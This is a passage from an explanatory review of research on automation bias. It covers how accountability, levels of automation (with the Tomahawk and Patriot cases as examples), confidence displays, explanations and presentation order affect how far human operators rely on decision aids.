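Their lapses were probably related, because both students were watching the same aid and could both assume that nothing was wrong when it gave no alert. Each may also have left some of the monitoring to the other. Skitka cites an experiment on social loafing in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The co-pilot also had arithmetic to do, which must have had some effect, and a colleague with no other task might have caught more. Skitka mentions a companion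 study in which automation bias persisted among professional pilots flying in pairs, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

These results partly support Cummings, who advised designers to involve as few people as possible in each decision. Having a colleague at the same screen did not measurably reduce the students' errors, so an organisation that relied on a second person would have a false sense of security. However, the pairs did no worse than individuals, and Skitka measured their errors, not how responsible they felt.

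The experiment also did not test a second person who examines the evidence without seeing the system's recommendation or the first person's verdict, and who answers for a separate conclusion. This arrangement seems the most likely to help, because the two people would be less likely to lapse at the same time and neither could assume that the other had done the work.

### Telling people that they are responsible

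Many organisations respond to automation bias by reminding staff that the final decision is theirs. *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played human-resources staff. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that scored each applicant's suitability. Both times, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual profiles.

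All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. Another group read that European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. They also read that they therefore had to verify the dashboard's assessment and that they were responsible for the selection. They expected to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

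| Group | Detailed profile pages opened in the first task | Correct choices out of five, first and second task | Rating of own decisions, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description only | 8.3 | 4.10 and 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Warned about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 and 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Told they were responsible | 10.5 | 4.16 and 4.19 | 4.16 |

Learning that they were responsible did not significantly change how much people checked the dashboard, as recorded by their clicks, or how well they chose. But they agreed more strongly than the other groups that they had checked it because they felt responsible under the law. This is a reason for caution about any study that relies on people's own reports of feeling accountable, including the one with pilots.

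The warning about errors led people to open more pages, but they did not choose significantly better applicants. They still rated their decisions more highly than the group given only the basic description rated theirs. A warning that raises people's confidence without improving their accuracy could do harm, for example if a manager then sees less need to review their decisions.

The task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. People who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better, with correlations of .49 in the first task and .34 in the second. This fits with checking being helpful, but more able or more motivated participants may have both checked more and chosen better.

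Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their participants might have responded more strongly if they had been held accountable for the decision process rather than the decision. That explanation does not fit their experiment very well, because participants were told to verify the dashboard and to expect questions about their reasoning. The experiment may instead have lacked a person to answer to, since a statute and later questions are a poor substitute for a respected listener whose opinion participants cannot guess.

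They also think that experiencing a system's failures may teach people more than hearing about them. They cite process-control experiments in which participants supervised a simulated industrial plant with help from a diagnostic aid. Participants who had encountered the aid's mistakes during training later checked its advice more often. This fits the integrated model described earlier, but the model also implies that the effect will fade if the system then works well for a long time.

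General education about AI is not enough to prevent misplaced deference. The Pakistani doctors whom ChatGPT misled had all taken a course on AI, although the trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Qazi and colleagues had more success with cues about the model's accuracy. Unlike Skitka's constant "Verify", such cues can help an operator judge how far to trust the advice.

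### What accountability makes people work on

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published experiments on accountability in people's work with automation, both involving people supervising a system. Wilkins tested a more cooperative task. Forty students each ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes alongside a second hospital run by a computer, and could lend it doctors, nurses and surgeons. Half had read that they would have to justify their strategies to an expert in an interview afterwards. The other half believed that no data could be recorded because a hard drive had broken.

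The students who expected an interview lent an average of 13.9 staff, compared with 9.3 in the other group. As a result, the computer's hospital treated about five more patients and the students' own hospital treated three fewer. The combined total rose from 135.8 to 137.6, which could be chance. León, Chiou and Wilkins later published the experiment as *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (2021).

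Accountability seems to have changed the students' priorities more than their overall performance. They may have thought generosity would be easier to defend in an interview than selfishness. The experiment did not test deference, because the computer recommended nothing. The comparison also mixes accountability with anonymity, since one group expected to justify its play and the other thought nobody would ever know how it had played.

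More recent work on AI advice examines incentives. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that overreliance is not solely the user's fault, but comes partly from the wrong incentives created by the way AI-assisted work is usually set up. Performance targets, rewards and accountability at work can all unintentionally affect reliance. For example, a hospital could undo the effect of careful monthly reviews of its radiologists' judgment by paying them per scan, because time spent questioning a box would then cost them money.

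### The forms of accountability with evidence behind them

The best-supported approach is to tell people before they start that they will have to justify the accuracy of their decisions, or their overall performance, to another person. The direct evidence that this reduces automation bias comes from an experiment on students, and Tetlock's wider research on judgment supports it. It is unclear from the experiment on pilots whether the approach also works for professionals who are already answerable for their work. There is no good evidence that simply telling operators they are responsible helps, and holding them accountable for speed gives them a reason to defer.

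General research on judgment strongly supports holding people accountable for how they reach a decision, but research on automation offers little support for it. This kind of accountability also avoids punishing people for bad luck in fields where careful people are often wrong. A sensible compromise would be to review both how an operator used the evidence and whether the decision was right.

For the radiologist, this could mean that senior colleagues review a random sample of her readings every month. The sample should include both boxes she accepted and boxes she rejected. If the reviewers question only her rejections, she will learn that agreeing with the software is the safe choice, and she may start to follow it to avoid blame.

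Wilkins points out that no one knows how long any benefit would last. Most experiments on accountability are short, whereas a radiologist may use the same software for years and come to find the monthly review as routine as the boxes. The reviewers can also defer to the system, and may accept the same mistakes she did if they see its boxes before they judge her readings.

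## How much the system decides: filtering, ranking, recommending and acting unless stopped

A monthly review can test a radiologist's judgment only if the software leaves part of the decision to her. A designer first chooses how much to leave to the operator. Software can remove unsuitable options, rank the rest, recommend one of them, or act on its own choice unless the operator stops it. Each of these saves the operator work but can also take away a chance to learn something about the case.

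### The decision ladder

The engineer Jens Rasmussen devised the decision ladder in 1976 to map the steps between noticing a problem and acting on it. One side covers analysing the situation, the top weighing the options, and the other side carrying out the decision. Between the steps are states of knowledge, meaning what a person knows after one step and needs for the next. Cummings and Guerlain used the ladder in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* to work out which steps a computer should take over.

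Their example was the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. The US Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike and to keep some circling until a target appeared. When one does, the controller has to work out which missiles could reach it, weigh how much each diversion would disrupt the original plan, predict the outcome, pick a missile and send the commands.

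People sometimes skip steps. If a superior orders the controller to use a particular missile, she can go straight from hearing about the target to sending the commands, without learning what the alternatives were. A computer's recommendation can have the same effect, because the computer works through the options and the controller does not gain the knowledge she would have gained by doing so herself.

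Cummings and Guerlain thought this loss was harmless for some steps. Checking which missiles have enough fuel and the right warhead only requires applying fixed rules, and doing that by hand for 128 missiles would overwhelm a person. But no fixed rule determines which of the remaining missiles is best. The controller may know that intelligence officers expect another target soon, or that one missile's communications are failing, and the computer's formula may include neither fact.

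The ladder also suggests why a final "confirm" button can be a poor safeguard. A controller who has skipped the earlier steps lacks the knowledge to answer "Is this the right missile?" She may accept a wrong choice even if she is conscientious and does not especially trust computers.

Filtering is riskier than Cummings and Guerlain imply, because it is safe only if the computer's data are correct. An operator who can reject a bad recommendation still cannot choose an option that never appears. Their own design reduces this risk by listing every missile available for redirection and leaving a blank where a missile cannot reach a target. The controller can then at least see that the computer has ruled that missile out, which a list of only the suitable missiles would hide.

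### The Tomahawk experiment

Cummings and Guerlain then tested whether a computer should also rank the suitable missiles. Sixty-four undergraduates at the University of Virginia trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz on the symbols. Each then decided twice which missile to redirect, using a printed table with missiles down the side and targets across the top. A number in a cell gave the time left to redirect that missile.

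For one of the two decisions, the table also had a circle beside each of three possible solutions, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. With this version, half of the students received intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account and that made its top suggestion wrong. Classmates timed every decision with stopwatches.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Time taken with and without suggestions | Faster with suggestions: F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001 |
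| Accuracy with and without suggestions | No significant difference: p = .222 |
| Accuracy with right and wrong suggestions | Lower when the suggestion was wrong: p = .024 |

The *p* values give the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. The suggestions clearly saved time, but there was no good evidence that they improved decisions overall. Students took no longer over wrong suggestions than over right ones, so they do not seem to have stopped to think when the ranking conflicted with the intelligence.

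Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the suggestions probably caused automation bias, but acknowledged that their test did not establish cause. The result is weaker than it sounds because it compares wrong advice with right advice, rather than with no advice. Students who received a wrong suggestion also had a harder problem, since they had to fit an extra piece of intelligence into their decision, and they might have made just as many mistakes without the circles. Giving the same problem and intelligence to students with a plain table would have settled this.

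The value of .024 is also hard to interpret, because Cummings and Guerlain used the McNemar test. This test is meant for paired observations, such as two answers from the same person, but different students saw the right and wrong suggestions.

The level numbers are also confusing. Cummings and Guerlain call the ranked suggestions level 2, but on the ten-level scale a shortlist of three is closer to level 3, and marking the best option with a black circle is close to a level 4 recommendation. Cummings's 2006 account of the experiment uses yet another numbering, so comparing what the students saw is safer than relying on the level numbers.

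For the next prototype, the designers automated the filtering but left controllers to make the choice unaided. They planned to reconsider once they knew more about how controllers made these decisions. This was a reasonable precaution for a new weapon, given that the suggestions had not improved accuracy. But it gave up speed, the one benefit the experiment had clearly shown, which matters when controllers have only a few minutes to redirect a missile.

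### Describing the problem or prescribing the response

A system can also help without ranking options. A status display describes the situation, and a command display shows what to do about it. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two types of display in a study of 27 pilots who flew 20 simulated landing approaches, most with ice building up on the aircraft.

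Ice can form on the wings or on the tail, and the two call for broadly opposite responses if the aircraft begins to stall. Nine pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that recommended a response, and nine had no aid. Both displays were right 70% of the time.

Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice, but with inaccurate information they did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar conditions. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) gives stall figures for the two displays combined.

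| Information the pilots received | Encounters that ended in a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

If those rates apply to all the encounters, an aid that is right 70% of the time leads to a stall in about 39% of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to bring the stall rate down to that of unaided pilots. That threshold is rough, because pilots would probably follow a more reliable aid more readily and do even worse when it failed.

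The command display may have done more harm because it made errors harder to notice. Pilots who read that the ice is on the tail can compare this with how the controls feel, but if they see only a recommended response, they first have to work out what diagnosis it implies, when flying the aircraft leaves them little time to do so.

Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, thought a command display might be better for an urgent problem such as a stall, and a status display better if a wrong action would have very severe consequences. A stall close to the ground meets both descriptions, so their advice does not settle the case they studied.

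### When extra automation makes no difference

More automation does not always produce more deference. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Fourteen worked without help, and the others each had one of three aids that diagnosed faults. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one.

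| What the aid did | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed the fault and listed the actions needed | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed the fault, listed the actions and carried them out if the student approved | 5 of 14 |

Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. The differences among the aided groups could easily be due to chance, though with groups this small, the study could also have missed a real difference. The aided groups may have had similar results because all three aids made the diagnosis, which was wrong, and differed only in what they did afterwards. Automating a later step can do little more to mislead someone who has already accepted a wrong diagnosis.

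Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the error. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Operators may therefore fail to take in the evidence even when an interface forces them to open it before approving an action.

The most automated aid did have other drawbacks. On the most complicated faults, students who used it skipped more checks, especially those that involved trying something and watching what happened. When Manzey and colleagues took the aids away, these students had become slightly worse at keeping the system stable by hand, while the other two aided groups had improved.

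### Suggested routes around a storm

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied in detail how a recommendation changes a person's thinking. They asked 30 airline pilots to replan four flights around bad weather while thinking aloud. Ten pilots sketched every route themselves, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set, such as "light turbulence". The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start.

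On the first flight, the computer's route passed close to the northern edge of a storm. Nine pilots in each of the groups with route suggestions chose it, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. Six of those ten stayed farther from the storm. The pilots who sketched drew the route one leg at a time, which led them to zoom in on the point where they could either turn south or keep going, and several then wondered whether the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a national map and saw that it avoided the storm. All of these routes were acceptable, but sketching had given pilots knowledge that the others lacked.

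The third flight tested what happens when that knowledge matters. The computer treated forecasts as certain, and it first suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas. One of the ten sketchers chose this route, as did three of the pilots who could request suggestions and four of those who received one automatically. With ten pilots in each group, the difference between one and four could be due to chance.

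Nine of the ten pilots who received the suggestion automatically worked out alternatives in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several considered a better route to the west, rejected it because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, and fell back on the computer's route without judging that route by the same standard.

The sketchers, who worked without suggestions, also chose some poor routes. On the second flight, four of them went south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map. On the third flight, one sketcher flew so far around the weather that he used 24% more fuel than necessary. The decision ladder maps what a person ought to know at each step, but these results show that people can do every step by hand and still not learn it.

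Layton and colleagues therefore called the advice to avoid excessive automation "too simplistic". They suggested that the computer could find the best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to compare them. The pilot would not have to search through hundreds of routes, and comparing two might prompt the same doubts about the forecast that sketching did. They did not test the idea, and they warned that pilots might still fixate on the computer's options and overlook a better one.

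### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Cummings, who dates the shootdowns to 2004, cites Patriot as a system that gave operators ten seconds to veto its decision to fire, but the official findings point to a wider set of causes.

The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and would have endangered the crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame.

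One contributing cause was the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment, which should have signalled that the aircraft was friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had probably lost power but appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working. The British inquiry also identified Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the Patriot crew's training as key factors. The battery was in "autonomous mode", which apparently refers to the state of its communications, not to automatic firing. US Central Command's investigation found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

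A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war as a whole. According to SpaceNews, the task force concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also criticised Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures, according to Kahn and colleagues.

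The ten-second veto cannot explain all of these incidents. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of them, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, which required the crew to approve the shot, and a person approved firing on a wrongly identified aircraft.

Their training helps explain why. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time. Critics said the training relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgment. Patriot had also earned a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews had therefore learned to react quickly and trust the system, which suited ballistic missile attacks much better than airspace full of friendly aircraft.

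Giving these crews a greater role would have helped only if they had also had better information. The task force found that troops could not combine data from Patriot's radar with data from other sensors on the battlefield. An operator who sees a track labelled as an incoming missile, receives no signal identifying it as friendly and cannot consult another radar has little basis for disagreeing with the system, whether it needs approval to fire or fires unless vetoed.

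### The same kind of system in the Navy

The US Navy's Aegis system, which protected the *Vincennes*, can do much the same things as Patriot. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show that an organisation's policy can matter as much as a system's design.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Most automated mode | Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person halts it | Fires at threats that meet set criteria unless a person halts it |
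| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement | Decisions by people |
| Who identifies an aircraft | Often the system | Several trained sailors, who can do so by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Emphasis in training | Drills and quick reactions | Possible equipment faults and the crew's own responsibility |
| Fatal errors discussed | Crews accepted false identifications in 2003 | The *Vincennes* crew misread a climbing airliner as a descending fighter in 1988 |

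The Navy's approach makes automation bias less likely but leaves more room for human error, as on the *Vincennes*. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach removes the risk. The comparison rests on only a few accidents, 15 years apart and in different wars, so it cannot show which approach is safer.

A crew that distrusts its equipment is not necessarily slower to shoot. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may malfunction, then says that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

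### Approving an action and vetoing it

Besides having opposite defaults, approval and veto differ in who controls the time and probably in how responsible the operator feels.

The designer sets the deadline for a veto. An operator who must approve an action can take longer, although the situation may worsen in the meantime. A 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues used a spacecraft simulation like the one described above. Manzey and colleagues report that, despite the deadline, participants whose aid acted unless vetoed spent longer checking its diagnoses than those who had to carry out the repairs themselves.

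The likely reason is that the veto period had a fixed length, so people gained nothing by finishing early. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, approval started the repair at once, and students with that aid responded in about 21 seconds, compared with 28 in the other aided groups. An approval button can encourage people to rush, while a long veto period can give them time to check, though ten seconds during an air attack leaves little time. Manzey and colleagues caution that practice effects and differences in time pressure make the 2002 result hard to interpret.

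When the operator reaches no decision, the better default depends on how often the system's alerts are right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose, for illustration, that failing to shoot down a real missile results in ten deaths and shooting down a friendly aircraft results in two.

| Share of alerts that are real missiles | Expected deaths per alert if the system fires | Expected deaths per alert if it holds fire |
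|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.0 |

In this example, holding fire becomes the better default when fewer than one alert in six is real. The share of alerts that are real depends on the situation as well as the equipment. It falls if the enemy launches fewer missiles and more friendly aircraft take off, so a default that saves lives on the first day of a war could lead to more deaths a week later.

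The effect on operators' sense of responsibility is harder to establish. People tend to judge harm they allow less severely than harm they cause, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. An operator who did not press "veto" may therefore attribute the launch to the machine more readily than one who pressed "approve". Yet in Douer and Meyer's model of a weapon system, an operator can have the same share in causing the outcome with either button. If so, the veto would act as a moral buffer, weakening the operator's sense of responsibility without reducing their influence.

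But an operator with ten seconds and no independent information has as little real choice as the drone overseers with one available action. Replacing the veto with an approval button might make the operator feel more responsible without improving the decision.

### When leaving more to the person costs lives

Requiring a person's approval does harm if the system is more accurate than the person or if the person is too slow. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003, and that the task force considered the system a "substantial success". If crews had needed to verify each missile themselves, some might have got through.

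As in Skitka's flight tasks, people in the spacecraft experiment did better overall with an aid, even though it misled many of them when it failed. Aided students diagnosed almost all of the 18 faults that the aid got right, and 24 of the 42 caught its one error. Overall, they diagnosed about 98% of the 19 faults, compared with about 91% for unaided students. At those rates, aided students would do better until the aid was wrong about a fifth of the time, although they would probably trust it less if it failed that often.

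Time pressure can strengthen the case for automation. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, including Cummings, describe an experiment in which 16 people, mostly students, matched missiles to missions. They had five minutes and could use a computer that produced a workable but usually imperfect plan. In one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left.

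The odds of calling on the computer were twice as high in that scenario, and overall performance did not fall significantly. The participant who did best under pressure trusted the computer's plan, used it after the new orders arrived, and then improved it by reassigning two missiles. Some others refused to use the computer because they expected to do better by hand, and the researchers had the impression that the new orders disrupted these people the most. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the computer but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

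That is one person's result in a small experiment, and relying on the computer's plans was fairly safe because they always met the basic requirements. But the experiment shows a use of automation that the Tomahawk designers had ruled out for their first version. A computer can quickly produce a complete answer, leaving a person time to consider information the computer lacks.

A designer could also vary how much the system decides by type of case. An air-defence system might fire at missiles unless a person stops it, because missiles arrive fast, but require approval before firing at aircraft. This would match each default to the time available and the likely harm from a mistake. This design would not have protected the Tornado, because the battery had classified the aircraft as a missile.

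## What the screen shows, in what order, and what effort it asks

Operators need a reason to question what they see, whether it is a track labelled "missile" on a Patriot display or a box around a harmless scar on a radiology scan. Two systems can automate the same steps and still differ in how often their operators notice a mistake. Much of the difference depends on whether the screen shows how uncertain a recommendation is, whether it offers anything the operator can check, when the recommendation appears, and how much work it takes to reject it.

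The aim is appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, uses that term for telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference.

### Showing how confident the system is

Suppose the radiologist knows that her software is right about 90% of the time. That figure is the same for every scan, so it doesn't help her decide about a particular box. A confidence display gives a separate figure for each recommendation, such as 97% for one box and 60% for the next, so she can concentrate on the doubtful ones.

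In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) compared the two kinds of information in another study of aircraft icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

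Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. Persisting with the wrong response leads towards a stall. However, the changing figure may also have drawn pilots' attention back to the ice, regardless of its value. A third group with a changing but meaningless figure would have shown how much of the benefit came from the information.

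A confidence display can mislead if the stated confidence is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw an AI's supposed judgement of which colour had more dots, along with its confidence, and then judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. They received feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time in every condition.

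| How stated confidence related to accuracy | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

Participants who saw exaggerated confidence initially accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation that converts stated confidence *c* into the participant's own estimate *v* that the AI is right:

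log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the participant's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* averaged 0.69, so a typical participant would take a stated confidence of 70% to mean that the AI was right about 77% of the time. In the condition with exaggerated confidence, the study's distributions imply that the AI was right only about a quarter of the time when it stated 70%. After each piece of feedback, the model adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the difference between the outcome and the participant's estimate.

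These results are encouraging for systems that consistently overstate or understate their confidence, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Right and wrong answers had such different confidence levels that an ideal observer could have told them apart 97% of the time. Feedback was also immediate, whereas a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result and may never learn whether she was right about some of the scans she passed as clear.

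People coped much worse when confidence was reversed. In that condition, 44% of participants had still not learned the pattern by the later trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. Few real systems would have a completely reversed scale, but a system could well give its highest confidence ratings to a particular kind of case that it gets wrong, such as scars that closely resemble tumours.

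People may also pay little attention to the confidence figure. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that the AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers. Its effect depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation.

### Explaining the recommendation

Designers have long hoped that explanations would expose a system's bad reasoning. If the software displays "irregular edge" as its reason for boxing a spot, and the edge is smooth, the radiologist should become suspicious. Early experiments seemed to support this hope, because people who received explanations made better decisions than people working alone.

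Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out a flaw in that evidence. In the experiments they reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it more often would have improved their results, even if they had learned nothing about when it was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the recommendation.

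| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the recommendation and its confidence | 89% |
| People with the recommendation, its confidence and an explanation | 88% |

People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the confidence figure did not significantly improve results in any of the three tasks. With the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. People seem to have taken the explanation as a reason to agree instead of examining it.

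The book reviews were an exception, with explanations making people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's errors in this task without help and learned to rely on the AI less.

The confidence figure was also hard to improve on. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews with the lower confidence scores, so it was wrong 28% of the time in that half and 4% of the time in the other. But the researchers had corrected the AI's raw confidence scores, which were poor, before the experiment. A product that displays uncorrected scores might do considerably worse.

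Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low. This seemed to make people less willing to follow the AI's doubtful recommendations, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Someone who has good reason to distrust a recommendation still has to work out the right answer.

### When explanations make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that the earlier failures occurred because checking an explanation often takes about as much effort as doing the task, which leaves people little to gain from it. For example, someone who wants to know whether highlighted words reflect a review fairly has to read the review, after which they no longer need the highlights.

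Five studies with a total of 731 people tested this using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

The table shows how much each change reduced overreliance. The estimates come from a statistical model and are not percentages. An interval entirely above zero is good evidence that the change reduced overreliance.

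| Change | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted route to an easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a highlighted route to a medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Adding a highlighted route to a hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Replacing a written route with a highlighted one in a hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Raising the payment for each correct hard maze from 1 cent to 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

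In an easy maze, people could find the exit themselves about as quickly as they could check the route. In a hard maze, with 50 rows and 50 columns, checking whether a highlighted line crossed a wall was much less work than searching for the exit. The written route contained the same information but was tedious to follow, and people did no better with it than with no explanation. When the researchers coloured the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

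This fits the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile. The highlighted route made checking easier, and the larger payment raised the operator's share of the loss from an error. A useful explanation gives the operator a quick check that will probably catch a wrong recommendation.

Real explanations rarely offer such a test. The researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, but a language model can justify a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people read a language model's explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in its answers but no better at telling which were correct.

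*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants answered a question alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their average confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. An explanation can therefore make operators more confident without making their decisions more accurate.

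Conversation might help, because users can ask a chatbot why it rejected an alternative or challenge a weak point. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), research has found that such exchanges can improve people's reliance compared with fixed explanations, but can also increase overreliance when the AI is wrong. If the chatbot answers every objection fluently, users may drop justified doubts.

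### Judging first or seeing the advice first

If the radiologist has to record her own verdict before the software's boxes appear, the software cannot affect that verdict, and any disagreement between her and the software becomes obvious.

The order in which an interface shows information affects how much people use AI output. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not revise their opinion after seeing the summary. This does not show that people reach better opinions when they see the summary last. But in earlier research cited in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people made better decisions if they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

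The main benefit is that two independent judgments are unlikely to both be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that the radiologist alone would be wrong on 20% of scans and the software on 10%, that their errors are unrelated, and that each scan needs only a yes or no.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's first verdict right | 72% | 8% |
| Radiologist's first verdict wrong | 18% | 2% |

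She and the software make the same mistake on only 2% of scans. They disagree on 26%, and her final accuracy depends on how she resolves those disagreements. She is wrong on 20% of all scans if she always keeps her own verdict, and on 10% if she always switches to the software's. She beats the software only if she picks the right side in more than 69% of the disagreements.

The doctors in the skin-disease study also answered before seeing the software's answer. When the two answers differed, the doctors chose the wrong one in just over a third of cases. If the radiologist did the same, her error rate would be about 11%, much better than if she worked alone but slightly worse than if she always accepted the software's answer. Recording a first judgment preserves independent evidence, but the operator still needs some way to tell which judgment to trust.

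The order also leads people to ignore good advice. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet their final accuracy was about 50%, far lower than they could have achieved by copying it. Each additional point of confidence in their own first answer reduced the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. Someone who would otherwise have switched half the time would then switch about 37% of the time.

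All of these participants answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show that the order caused their reluctance. But other research suggests that a strong first opinion makes people less receptive to advice. People often discount advice that is far from their initial judgment, according to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to rely on the AI too little.

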